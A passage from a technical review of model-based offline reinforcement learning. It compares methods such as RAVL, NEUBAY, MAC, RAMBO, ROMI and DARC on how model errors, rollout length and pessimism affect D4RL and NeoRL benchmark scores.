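The critics start from different random weights. Their estimates converge on states they have trained on, so the minimum there is close to the average, but vary widely on states none of them has trained on. If ten critics all value a familiar state at about 50, a reward of 1 gives a target near 50.5. If their estimates for an edge-of-reach state range from 20 to 90, the same reward gives a target of 20.8, so the policy has little incentive to go there. In the toy environment, the critics' estimates did vary much more at edge-of-reach states, and RAVL behaved almost exactly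 like the version with the correct values. An added term in the training loss keeps the critics from becoming too similar.

RAVL borrows this from EDAC, a model-free method that trains many critics on recorded transitions. In EDAC, it discourages actions that differ from the behaviour policy's. In RAVL, rollouts already include the current policy's actions, so mostly unfamiliar *states* lose value, and the policy can move further from the recorded behaviour.

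RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics on the nine datasets in the table above. This difference of about two points is the most direct estimate available of how much wrong transitions lower scores on this benchmark. Some individual datasets changed more. With the true dynamics, walker2d medium gained 15 points and hopper medium gained 11, while walker2d medium-expert lost 12.

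The settings also help explain why model errors did so little harm. On all six of the hopper and walker2d datasets, RAVL used single-step rollouts and drew half of each training batch from real data. The result supports the claim that one-step errors on these robots hardly matter to a method that handles edge-of-reach states, but it doesn't show the same for rollouts of hundreds of steps.

Over all twelve datasets, including the random ones, RAVL averaged 77.3, MOBILE 80.0 and EDAC 76.0. The learned model therefore added little to EDAC overall, though it helped on halfcheetah medium (78.7 against 65.9) and halfcheetah medium-replay (74.9 against 61.3).

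Sims and colleagues go further and argue that earlier penalties worked by accident, because uncertainty is high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. As evidence, they report that MOPO's penalty correlates with the disagreement among RAVL's critics, at 0.49 on hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah medium. Correlations of this size are consistent with their explanation, but the penalties could well have been correcting for model errors too.

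The paper reports that models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, and calls errors in the dynamics "a second orthogonal problem", meaning a separate one that may need its own remedy. On V-D4RL, where the agent sees camera images, the researchers kept a penalty on model uncertainty because RAVL scored better with it than without it. The combination averaged 37.6 against 35.5 for the method it was built on, with standard deviations of 7 and 12, so the gain is uncertain.

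### An agent that prepares for many environments

RAVL keeps rollouts short and treats the values at their ends as unreliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, which uses long rollouts and drops the penalties.

NEUBAY is short for "neutral Bayesian". It maximises the average return over all plausible models, whereas a pessimistic method prepares for the worst one. It trains 128 networks, keeps the 100 most accurate on held-out data and treats them as equally likely versions of the environment. Each rollout uses the same network throughout, whereas MBPO picks one again at every step. The policy also has a memory of the whole episode, so it can work out which version it seems to be in and change its behaviour accordingly. This test-time adaptation involves no further training.

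A two-armed slot machine illustrates the benefit. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and the dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. The networks' predictions are similar for arm 0 but differ widely for arm 1, where the uncertainty is roughly ten times as high. A large enough uncertainty penalty makes the agent pull arm 0 forever. NEUBAY's agent tries arm 1 for a while and then keeps whichever arm pays better. Over 100 pulls, arm 0 alone would pay out about 50 times. If arm 1 pays 1% of the time, trying it ten times loses about 5 of those payouts, and if it pays 99% of the time, the agent collects about 99.

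The slot machine example illustrates caution in general, because a slot machine has no next state for a model to get wrong. In the running example, suppose half the networks predict *s*₁ and half predict *s*₂. Action *a* is then worth (9 + 3.6)/2 = 6.3 on average against 5.4 for *b*, so the agent takes *a*, whereas MOBILE's penalty made the policy choose *b*. If *a* really leads to *s*₂, the agent earns 3.6, which is 1.8 less than *b* would have given. But it has trained at *s*₂ in many rollouts and will pick the better action there, and it can take *b* if the same situation comes up later in the episode. If all 100 networks predict *s*₁, the agent lacks this training and is in the same position as with any other method.

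### Why longer rollouts shrink the guess

Chaining the Bellman updates along a rollout of *H* steps gives the starting state a target of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1}\;+\;\gamma^H\,Q(\hat s_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H})$$

The model predicts the rewards in the sum, and the last term is the critic's value estimate for the state where the rollout stops. If that state is edge-of-reach, the estimate is a guess. Its weight in the target is γ<sup>*H*</sup>, which at γ = 0.99 is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64, 8% after 256 and 0.6% after 512.

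A longer rollout therefore relies less on the critic's estimate and more on the model's predictions, which helps only while those predictions are decent. Ni and colleagues prove a bound on the critic's error relative to the policy's exact return *in the learned model*, so the bound doesn't cover any difference between the model and reality.

NEUBAY also needs a rule for ending rollouts. It measures uncertainty as the spread of the networks' mean predictions and takes the largest value over all recorded state-action pairs as a threshold. A rollout ends when an imagined step exceeds that threshold, when it reaches the episode's time limit, or when the robot has fallen according to the real environment's termination rule. Unlike MOReL's HALT, stopping for uncertainty carries no penalty. The critic's estimate at the last state still enters the target, so edge-of-reach states remain, but most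 are far enough ahead that discounting greatly weakens their effect.

The rollouts really are long. In 21 of the 23 tasks with long episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000. (Three quarters of rollouts were no longer than the 75th percentile, so the typical one was shorter than these figures suggest.)

NEUBAY's networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each hidden layer to a fixed size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the distance covered in *H* steps grows at most in proportion to *H*, whereas it can grow exponentially in ordinary networks.

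### What the measurements show

To measure compounding error, Ni and colleagues fed recorded action sequences to their models and compared the predicted states with the recorded ones, across 18 combinations of training and test data. Without layer normalisation, the worst rollouts diverged in 16 combinations and the median rollout in 12. On halfcheetah medium-expert, these models' predictions diverged within about ten steps. No rollouts diverged when the models used layer normalisation.

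A bounded prediction can still be wrong. The actions also came from recordings, so no policy was exploiting the models' errors. The rank correlation between the uncertainty measure and the error was 0.80 on halfcheetah medium-expert but below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 combinations. The paper argues, reasonably, that a stopping rule can work with a less accurate uncertainty measure than a penalty needs, because the measure only has to put the worst errors beyond the threshold.

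The overestimation was measured in experiments that shortened the rollouts. Lowering the threshold so that a rollout stops once its uncertainty reaches that of the most uncertain tenth of the recorded data cuts rollouts to roughly 1 to 10 steps. The critic's average estimate on recorded data then rose far above the policy's actual performance, and scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets. Fixed rollout lengths gave similar results. The averages below are over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets.

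| Rollout length | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always 3 steps | 14.8 |
| Always 10 steps | 24.8 |
| Always 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Until uncertainty exceeds the largest value in the data | 80.1 |

This is good independent support for the edge-of-reach account because every row used the same models. Policies trained in them were useless with short rollouts and good with long ones, however accurate the models were. Halfcheetah again suffered least, scoring 71.2 on medium-expert data with three-step rollouts, compared with 1.7 for hopper and 2.2 for walker2d.

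The last two rows of the table, however, suggest that wrong transitions do contribute to the failures. Stopping rollouts based on the models' uncertainty scored ten points higher than using a fixed 256 steps, and on walker2d medium it raised the score from 60.2 to 106.4. If the models were accurate everywhere, stopping early in uncertain places should not help. Adaptive rollouts can also run past 256 steps, so some of the gain may come from extra length, but avoiding wrong transitions probably accounts for a good part of it.

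NEUBAY's targets are still slightly conservative because they use the lower of two estimates drawn from ten critics, a milder version of RAVL's rule. Replacing that scheme with standard SAC lowered the average score from 80.1 to 70.3. The SAC version scored 23.6 with short rollouts, so rollout length affected the score far more than the choice of critics did.

Adding a small uncertainty penalty to the long rollouts made no difference on average, and a strong one cut the locomotion score to 57.4. On Hopper medium, however, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with a modest one. The medium data are narrow, so the networks could easily be wrong together about actions outside them.

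### Results on 33 datasets

The comparison uses NeoRL as well as D4RL. NeoRL has the same three running robots, but its recorded policies behave more predictably and cover a narrower range of behavior. The competitors in the table are the best model-based methods for each group.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best model-based competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
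| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL ant mazes | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor recorded behaviour and 5 of 7 with decent and fairly varied behaviour, but only 3 of 15 with narrow data. The researchers tuned two settings per dataset on performance in the real environment.

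On the running robots, memory mattered less than the slot machine example suggests. Without it, NEUBAY's average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8. Most of the success on these robots, then, comes from long rollouts and little of it from adapting. Memory mattered much more in the ant mazes, where the agent has to learn the layout as it goes. Removing it cut the average on the four datasets where NEUBAY made any progress from 43.2 to 1.3.

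### Telling the two causes apart

Sims and colleagues varied the model's accuracy but kept its rollouts short, while Ni and colleagues varied the rollout length but used learned models throughout. Their averages over the nine datasets that both teams used cover three of the four combinations of model accuracy and rollout length.

| | Short rollouts, no penalty | Long rollouts, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
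| Learned model | 15.2 (NEUBAY, 3 steps) | 86.5 (NEUBAY, 256 steps) |
| True dynamics | 38.5 (Sims and colleagues) | Not run |

The first row is a fair comparison, but the first column compares two methods that differ in almost everything, so the gap between 15.2 and 38.5 may have nothing to do with accuracy.

Some older evidence suggests that model errors do matter when rollouts are long. MOReL uses rollouts of up to 500 steps, and when Kidambi and colleagues removed HALT, real performance still fell after a few hundred updates. Model exploitation can explain this drop, but edge-of-reach states hardly can, because a guessed value at the end of a 500-step rollout would carry a weight of less than 1%. More recently, *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on full-episode rollouts. As Ni and colleagues read the results, these rollouts helped most with a strong uncertainty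 penalty and could lower the score with a light one.

An experiment could separate the causes by testing every combination of model accuracy and rollout length. To vary accuracy, it could blend the learned model with the simulator at, say, 0%, 50%, 90% and 100%, as Sims and colleagues did for one dataset. To vary length, it could use fixed rollouts of 1, 5, 50 and 500 steps, with the same total number of imagined transitions each time. Every run would use the same critics, settings fixed in advance, and no uncertainty penalty, since a penalty changes with accuracy. Ten or more runs per combination would be sensible, because the standard deviation on hopper medium-replay with true dynamics was 32 points.

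Besides affecting the guessed value at the end, long rollouts give the policy different training data. A further set of runs could keep the rollouts short and supply correct values at their last states, as in the toy environment. Running the current policy onwards from each last state in the same blended model and adding up the rewards would give these values. If these runs did as well as the long rollouts, the guessed values would explain the failures; otherwise, the training data would matter too.

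Each run should record three numbers for the finished policy: the critic's estimate, the policy's return in the model and its return in the simulator. They split the total error into two parts:

$$\text{estimate}-J_{\text{real}}=\left(\text{estimate}-J_{\text{model}}\right)+\left(J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{real}}\right)$$

In the running example, the policy's return is 9 in the model and 3.6 in reality. If the critic's estimate were 40, the total error would be 36.4, of which 31 would be the critic's and 5.4 the model's. The critic's estimate doesn't enter the difference between the two returns, so that difference measures policy-model inconsistency, and edge-of-reach errors can affect it only by changing which policy comes out of training. (SAC's bonus for randomness would have to count in all three numbers or in none.)

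Existing results suggest that on the standard locomotion datasets, rollout length would have a much larger effect than model accuracy, which would begin to matter at 50 steps or more. The outcome is much harder to predict on tasks such as the jumping halfcheetah, where the policy must behave unlike the data. The experiment would be most informative on these harder tasks, because the true-dynamics test has covered only nine datasets from three robots whose movements are easy to learn.

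## Can the model be trained to make less harmful errors?

Some methods change the learned model's predictions, whereas penalties, extra critics and longer rollouts leave them as they are. These methods either make the model more accurate or make it deliberately pessimistic, so that it predicts worse outcomes for the policy than the data suggest and its errors push the policy towards caution. Either change can raise a benchmark score, so a higher score does not show that the model has become more accurate.

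With either kind of method, the dataset cannot show whether a new prediction for a state and action is better than the old one if it contains no transitions near them. In the running example, if the behaviour policy never took *a* in *s* or anywhere similar, no further training on the dataset can reveal that *a* leads to *s*₂ and not to *s*₁. How a method handles such state-action pairs therefore matters more than how well it fits the recorded data.

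### Training on several steps at once

An ordinary model is trained to predict one step at a time, with every recorded transition weighted equally, although its errors compound over a rollout. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that some transitions matter more than others for long predictions. An early error changes the end of a rollout far more than a late one where the dynamics amplify small differences, but less where the dynamics damp them.

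In *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an any-step model, a recurrent network that predicts the state *k* steps ahead from a state and the next *k* actions, for any *k* from 1 to a maximum *m*. To predict each new state in a rollout, the algorithm picks *k* at random and starts from the state *k* steps earlier, using the actions taken since. With *m* = 3 it goes back two states on average, so a state 100 steps into a rollout depends on a chain of about 50 predictions instead of 100.

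The design also gives an uncertainty estimate without an ensemble. The network can predict the same next state from *m* different starting points, and the spread of those predictions becomes a penalty in the Bellman update. As with MOPO, the theory assumes that the penalty always covers the model's error, but this is not guaranteed. In the running example, all *m* predictions end with the same unrecorded action *a*. The same network could easily predict *s*₁ from every starting point, making the penalty small.

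The successor model, ADM-v2, encodes the starting state once and updates an internal summary with each action. Lin and colleagues used it to simulate complete episodes, keeping the uncertainty penalty, and report state-of-the-art scores on D4RL and NeoRL, whereas other models got worse at that length. They also estimated a policy's return by averaging returns over episodes simulated with ADM-v2, which was more accurate than other offline estimates on a benchmark for that task.

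Their bound on the gap between a policy's return in the model and in reality shows what training on several steps can improve. Let δ be the largest total variation error of any prediction up to *m* steps ahead, measured on states that the behaviour policy visits. Let ε<sub>π</sub> be the largest total variation distance between the new policy's actions and the behaviour policy's. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

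$$\frac{2\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

At *m* = 1 this is the usual bound for a one-step model. With *m* = 5 and γ = 0.99, the first term is smaller than the one-step version as long as δ is less than 4.9 times the one-step error, which is plausible if errors build up quickly. The other two terms do not contain *m*. If the new policy's action probabilities differ from the recorded ones by 1%, these two terms add up to 202, which is more than the maximum possible return of 100. The bound therefore reflects any-step models' slower build-up of errors on familiar behaviour, but it shows no improvement for new actions.

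Li and colleagues measured both situations. They trained a model that predicts the end state in a single pass from the starting state and up to 100 actions. They also retrained the 2025 any-step model on stretches of up to 100 steps, since its published settings use only two or three. The table gives the mean squared error, in normalised units, for a simulated humanoid. The training data came from an expert policy with short random stretches mixed in.

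| Test actions | Steps ahead | Single-pass model | Any-step, trained on up to 100 steps | Any-step, trained on up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Like the training data | 100 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Random | 1 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Random | 100 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The retrained any-step model nearly matches the single-pass model, so the length of the training stretches matters more than the network's design. Training on longer stretches more than doubled the any-step model's one-step error, which is a drawback for methods that use very short rollouts. At 100 steps, it cut the error by 61% on familiar actions but by only 21% on random ones.

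Li and colleagues did not train any policies, and their single-pass model would be hard to use for that because it needs the whole action sequence in advance, while a policy chooses each action after seeing the current state. An algorithm could run the model again at every step, but the separate predictions may not form a consistent path.

Long training stretches also waste computation early on, when the model's later predictions are still very inaccurate. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, stopped each training stretch once five prediction heads disagreed by more than a threshold. On simulated recordings of the four-legged robot ANYmal, this model's error was 0.288 at 32 steps and 0.389 at 160 steps, compared with 0.314 and 0.429 for a model always trained on 32 steps, and 0.274 and 0.458 for one trained on 8 steps. The adaptive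 version needed 72% fewer prediction steps in training than the 32-step version. The test recordings came from the same policies as the training data, so these results again apply to behaviour similar to that in the training data.

### Better predictions without better policies

A more accurate model does not necessarily produce a better policy. In *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022) trained models on data from five policies of varying skill. They penalized the variance of the prediction loss across the five policies to discourage the model from fitting some policies' data well and the rest poorly. The penalty improved both average and worst-case predictions on data from policies not used in training.

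Clark and colleagues compared four penalty strengths, three of them above zero, and training with a penalty gave the best policy on six of nine datasets. This is weak evidence that the penalty helps, because one of those three strengths would come out best about that often by chance. The strongest penalty gave the best policy on five datasets, which is more than chance would suggest. But the models' accuracy on unseen policies did not correlate well with the returns of the policies trained in them.

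Clark and colleagues also tried starting rollouts from states in datasets that the model had not trained on, which directly tests whether better generalisation can replace missing data. No setting produced a good policy. They think the new states were too different from the training data.

### Predicting the result of a whole chunk of actions

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, reduce the number of recursive predictions further. Their method, MAC, uses a model that takes a state and a chunk of ten actions and predicts the state after the tenth, while a companion network predicts the discounted reward collected along the way. Ten model calls cover 100 steps. Long rollouts help mainly by reducing reliance on the value estimate at the end, and MAC keeps this benefit while giving errors a tenth as many chances to compound as a model that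 predicts one step at a time.

To test whether chunks reduce error, Park and colleagues trained models with chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions and followed a recorded path for 100 steps on a robot-arm puzzle task. The one-step model's error diverged, while models with longer chunks accumulated much less error. Policies did best with a moderate chunk length, because predicting 25 steps without seeing the states in between is difficult.

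MAC also replaces the usual actor with a generative network that learns to imitate the recorded chunks. The network proposes several chunks (32 at test time), and the agent executes the one the critic scores highest. As a result, the model mostly predicts the outcomes of chunks that resemble recorded ones, and MAC needs no uncertainty penalty.

MAC deals with missing data by avoiding model predictions for actions the data don't contain. If the behaviour policy never took *a* in *s*, the imitating network will almost never propose it, and the policy takes *b*. It would also take *b* if the model were right about *a*. The protection is weaker when the data contain a few examples of *a*. If we treat *a* as a single choice and 1% of the recorded actions in *s* were *a*, at least one of 32 proposals would be *a* about 28% of the time, and the critic would pick it because the model overrates it.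 Protection also weakens along a rollout, since after the first chunk the imitating network must propose actions for a predicted state that may resemble nothing in the data.

MAC performs impressively on manipulation tasks and poorly on locomotion. Trained on 100 million recorded transitions, it solved a long puzzle task 99% of the time, while no other model-based method tested exceeded 1%. On a task with eight cubes, it succeeded 30% of the time and the other model-based methods scored 0%. SHARSA, the best model-free method, scored 91% on the puzzle and 19% on the cubes. But when a simulated humanoid had to walk through a giant maze, MAC scored 0% and the best model-free method scored 82%. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the sudden changes that occur when feet touch the ground, which are also hard for one-step models to predict.

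Part of MAC's success comes from limiting the policy rather than from better predictions. When Park and colleagues kept the rest of the method but trained the policy to follow the critic's gradient instead of choosing among imitated chunks, the success rate fell from 100% to 40% on one manipulation task and from 85% to 23% on another.

### Filtering implausible transitions

In 2023, Fan-Ming Luo and others proposed MOREC, which filters the model's predictions instead of changing the model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and MOREC applies the same idea to the environment. It learns a "dynamics reward" that is high for transitions resembling the recorded ones, much as a classifier could learn to tell recorded transitions from imagined ones. During a rollout, the model draws a batch of candidate next states, and MOREC favours the one with the highest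 dynamics reward.

The filter can only choose among the candidates it receives. If *s*₁ is at 0, *s*₂ is at 1 and every network predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then *s*₂ is 20 standard deviations away and will never be in the batch. At best, the filter could end the rollout, but only if the dynamics reward is low for the move from *s* to *s*₁, and that score is also an extrapolation if *a* is unrecorded in *s*. MOREC's premise is that the rule behind real transitions generalises further than the transitions do. That is plausible for physics, where one law covers many states, but the dataset can't confirm it at any particular unrecorded action.

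### Asking people which rollout looks real

*RENEW* adds information that the dataset lacks by showing a person two imagined rollouts and asking which is more realistic. Someone who could not steer a robot can often still see that a rollout is impossible, for example because an object passes through a wall. The method asks about realism rather than success because an impossible rollout can look more successful, as when an agent reaches its goal sooner by walking through walls.

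The answers train the model directly. For a rollout σ, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each of its transitions. The model's implied probability that a person will prefer σ⁰ to σ¹ is

$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

If the two sums are −10 and −12, the predicted probability that the person prefers σ⁰ is 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the person prefers σ⁰. If the person prefers σ¹, the loss is 2.13, and the update makes the transitions in σ¹ more likely and those in σ⁰ less likely.

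Models trained on comparisons alone needed about a million of them to match the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions gave. *RENEW* therefore starts from a pretrained model and spends its comparisons on rollouts that begin where an ensemble disagrees most. In a 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. In a 20 × 20 maze, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%. With randomly chosen starting points, it reached 93.2% in both mazes. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, comparisons from high-disagreement starting points improved the pretrained model, while those from random starting points made it worse.

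These experiments are a proof of concept. A program with access to the true transitions made the comparisons, so these contained no human mistakes. The main experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired models performed better.

*RENEW* can correct a prediction at an unrecorded state and action, which the other methods for accuracy can do only by generalising. But a person must be able to see the error, and the networks in the ensemble must disagree about it. In the running example, a person would reject *s*₁ if reaching it meant walking through a wall. If *s*₁ is an ordinary state that does not follow from *a*, the rollout looks fine. If all the networks predict *s*₁, the algorithm is unlikely to request feedback on it.

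### A model trained against the policy

The pessimistic methods treat offline training as a game. The policy tries to maximise its return, and the model tries to minimise it while staying consistent with the data. Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun gave the theory in 2021, and Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes turned it into a practical algorithm, RAMBO, in 2022. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\hat T}\;\Big\{\lambda\,V^{\pi}_{\hat T}-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\log\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

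where *V* is the policy's value in the model, *D* is the offline dataset and λ is the adversarial weight. The second term rewards the model for fitting the recorded transitions. The first pushes it to predict next states that are bad for the policy.

RAMBO's published form gives its adversarial term a weight, λ, of 0.0003. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with weights of 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. The three smallest weights gave almost the same value estimates and scores, so the adversarial term had practically no effect at these weights. At 0.05 and 0.1, the value estimates diverged to very negative numbers and performance collapsed. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

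A simplified calculation suggests why no weight λ works well. Suppose the recorded next state is at 0, the model predicts it with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the value falls by 6 for every unit of distance. The loss is lowest when the prediction shifts by 6 × λ × 0.05², which is 0.0000045 at λ = 0.0003 and 0.0015 at λ = 0.1, both negligible. At an unrecorded action, however, the data term does not directly constrain the prediction, so any λ above zero keeps pushing it towards lower values, and the weight mainly determines how fast this happens. As the critic learns from the worse predictions, its values fall, and training can then push the model towards even worse ones.

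RAMBO therefore makes the model's predictions pessimistic exactly where there are no data. In the running example, a large enough λ would move the prediction for *a* away from *s*₁ until *b* looked better, and the policy would correctly choose *b*. It would also choose *b* if *a* really led to *s*₁. The adversary may also move the prediction to an impossible state, since the only requirement is that the critic's estimate there is low.

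The runs with λ = 0 had neither an adversary nor an uncertainty penalty, yet they scored about as well as RAMBO, so the adversarial term was not what kept them stable. Sims and colleagues and Ni and colleagues found that short rollouts without a penalty usually fail. One possible reason for the difference is the mixture of data. Qiao and colleagues, who built their method on RAMBO's code, draw half of each training batch from the recorded transitions, compared with 5% in MOPO. They did not test this explanation.

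### Aiming for the worst value nearby

ROMI, proposed as a replacement for RAMBO, builds on value-aware model learning, an idea from 2017. This method trains a model to predict a state with the right value, rather than the right next state as in ordinary model learning, so errors that don't affect the return aren't penalized. ROMI makes this idea pessimistic in three steps.

1. For each recorded transition, the algorithm takes the next state *s'* and imagines a ball of radius ξ around it. It draws ten points from the ball by adding noise to *s'* and finds the one with the lowest value according to the critic.
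2. It compares that lowest value with the average value of the states that the model predicts. The loss is the squared difference: $$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(\hat s)\big]-\min_{i}V(\tilde s_i)\Big)^2$$ where the $\tilde s_i$ are the ten points.
3. It does not minimise this loss directly, because a model that only had to match a value could predict any state with that value, however unlike the real one. A small extra network instead gives each recorded transition a weight between 0.5 and 2. The model trains to predict the recorded next states under these weights, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the resulting model has a lower loss in step 2.

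Suppose action *b* is in the data and its next state is worth 6. If the lowest of the ten points is worth 5.2, the model's target prediction after *b* is a state worth 5.2. A larger ξ lowers the target's value. But the model still trains on recorded next states, and the weights differ by at most a factor of four, so the model can become pessimistic only by fitting some transitions more closely than others.

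On halfcheetah medium-expert, raising ξ from 0.01 to 10 nevertheless lowered the critic's values gradually, as intended, and without divergence. The weighting in the third step also helped. Without it, prediction errors were higher and scores lower on the two medium-replay datasets that Qiao and colleagues tested.

ROMI derives its ball from a limit on the average distance an adversary may move the model's predictions (the Wasserstein distance). The ball and the limit can give different worst cases when the value drops suddenly. For example, suppose *s*₁ is at 0 with a value of 10, *s*₂ is at 1 with a value of 4, and the value stays at 10 until just before *s*₂. With ξ = 0.1, the lowest value in the ball around *s*₁ is still 10. But an adversary with an average limit of 0.1 could move a tenth of the probability to *s*₂, which lowers the expected value to 9.4. With a small radius, ROMI can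 miss a sharp boundary such as the one between standing and falling.

### What the bound on the critic covers

Qiao and colleagues prove that for every state and action in the rollouts, the learned critic satisfies

$$Q_{\text{true}}-\frac{\gamma(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\hat Q\;\le\;Q_{\text{true}}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε₁ is the largest gap between the value that the model predicts and the pessimistic target, and ε₂ is the largest gap between the real next state's value and that target. At γ = 0.99, each unit of ε₁ raises the limit on the critic's overestimate by 99. If the critic's value changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then ε₁ is at most *L* times the sum of ξ and the model's largest prediction error in the rollouts. With *L* = 1, ξ = 0.1 and a prediction error of 0.1, the critic could overestimate by up to 19.8. A larger ξ raises this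 limit, although ξ is meant to make the critic more cautious.

More importantly, the upper limit does not cover transition mismatch. The proof computes the "true" value using the best-fitting model's transitions, not the environment's. The two agree closely where there is plenty of data. But if the best-fitting model predicts *s*₁ after an unrecorded *a*, a critic that values *a* at 9 satisfies the upper limit, even though the real return of *a* is 3.6.

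### Scores on D4RL and NeoRL

Qiao and colleagues trained every method for one million steps, with five runs each for ROMI. The table gives averages over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets and nine NeoRL datasets.

| Method | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|
| CQL (no model) | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| MOPO | 64.1 | 28.7 |
| RAMBO | 67.0 | 42.5 |
| MOBILE | 71.5 | 50.7 |
| Count-based penalty (Kim and Oh) | 77.3 | Not run |
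| ROMI | 79.5 | 52.5 |

ROMI beat RAMBO on 11 of the 12 D4RL datasets, tied on the other, and won on all nine NeoRL datasets. Its advantage over other methods is less clear. MOBILE's published average, from three million training steps, is level with ROMI's. On NeoRL, ROMI is less than a point ahead of CQL and well behind NEUBAY and VIPO, though their scores come from different code. Qiao and colleagues chose ξ and the rollout length separately for each dataset by performance. The best-performing ξ ranged from 0.01 to 1, so a user without a simulator would have to guess ξ from a 100-fold range.

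The scores do not show what ROMI does at unrecorded actions. Qiao and colleagues apply the pessimistic target only to recorded transitions and rely on generalisation for everything else, because applying the target to the policy's own actions could drive the values arbitrarily low, as in RAMBO. In the running example, this could make the wrong action, *a*, look even better relative to *b*. If ROMI fully reached its target for the recorded *b*, the value of *b* would fall from 5.4 to 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68, while the unrecorded *a* might keep its value of 9. Whether some of the pessimism spreads from *b* to *a* depends on how the networks generalise, and no term in the training loss controls that.

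## Can training make a policy behave the same in the model and in reality?

Even with a better model, a policy can visit different states in the model than in reality. Several methods therefore train the policy to reduce that difference. They train a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones, and most then lower the reward for transitions that look imagined. The most ambitious is Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization (DAMO), which Zhou and colleagues designed for cases like that of *s*₁ and *s*₂. It aims to make the policy behave the same way in the model and in the real environment, although an offline algorithm never observes the policy's behavior in the latter.

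### From a classifier to a density ratio

The classifier is a network *h*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) that outputs the probability that a transition is real. It trains on equal numbers of recorded and imagined transitions by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\log h\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}\left[\log(1-h)\right]$$

Suppose a certain transition makes up 0.5% of the recorded data and 2% of the imagined data. In balanced batches, one in five copies of it is real, so the loss is lowest when *h* is 0.2. The best classifier's odds, *h*/(1 − *h*), equal the real share divided by the imagined share. Turning this upside down gives

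$$\log\frac{\text{imagined share}}{\text{real share}}=\log\frac{1-h}{h}$$

For this transition the log ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. It is zero for a transition equally common in both sets and negative for one the model produces too rarely. With continuous states the shares become probability densities, which is why the ratio is called a density ratio. Estimating either density alone would be hard for a robot with many joints, but the classifier only has to learn where the two differ.

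The correction subtracts α times this log ratio from the reward, where α is a weight. In the running example, *a* is worth 9 in the model and *b* is worth 5.4. If α is 2 and *b* carries no penalty, the policy switches to *b* once the log ratio for the move to *s*₁ exceeds 1.8, which requires *h* to be below about 14%.

### Practising in one environment for another

In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) derived the correction for an agent that trains in a "source" environment and then acts in a "target" environment with different dynamics. The source can be a simulator, a practice facility or a learned model of the target. They called their method DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers).

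The derivation starts from a distribution over trajectories that the agent ought to produce. A trajectory is more desirable the likelier it is under the target's dynamics and the more reward it earns. The agent's actual trajectories follow the source's dynamics. DARC minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is the average log ratio of one to the other and is zero only when they match. This turns out to be the same as training in the source with SAC's usual bonus for randomness and one extra reward term:

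$$\Delta r=\log p_{\text{target}}(s'\mid s,a)-\log p_{\text{source}}(s'\mid s,a)$$

If a wall blocks the middle of a room in the target but not in the source, moves through the middle get a large negative Δ*r*, so the agent learns to walk around the wall. Δ*r* is zero where the dynamics agree.

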